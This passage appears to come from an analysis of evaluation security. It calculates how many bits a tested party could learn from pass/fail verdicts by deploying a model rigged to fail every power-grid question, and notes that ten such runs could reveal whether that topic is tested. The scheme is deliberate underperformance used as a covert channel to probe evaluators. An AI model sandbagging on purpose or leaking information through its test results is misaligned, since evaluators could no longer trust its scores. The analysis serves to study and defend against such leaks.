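At one bit per verdict, a cap of ten runs limits the total leak to ten bits. If only the evaluator receives the verdicts, nothing can leak through them until the evaluator tells somebody or visibly acts on them.

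A stateless model can usually send much less than one bit per verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 150 right answers, and a model with 80% accuracy is set up to fail every question about power grids. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 97% chance of passing a test with no such questions and about a 57% chance of passing a test with twelve of them. A receiver who thought both tests equally likely beforehand would learn about 0.19 bits from the verdict. The tested party could raise this to about 0.25 bits by adjusting the model's overall accuracy to suit the pass mark.

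The tested party could still answer the power-grid question fairly reliably by using ten versions with the same rule, if the versions' ordinary mistakes were independent. It would learn nothing else from those ten runs, but a rival state might consider that one fact worth having. The approach would also be risky, because the evaluator would hold ten sets of full answers in which the model had failed every question about power grids.
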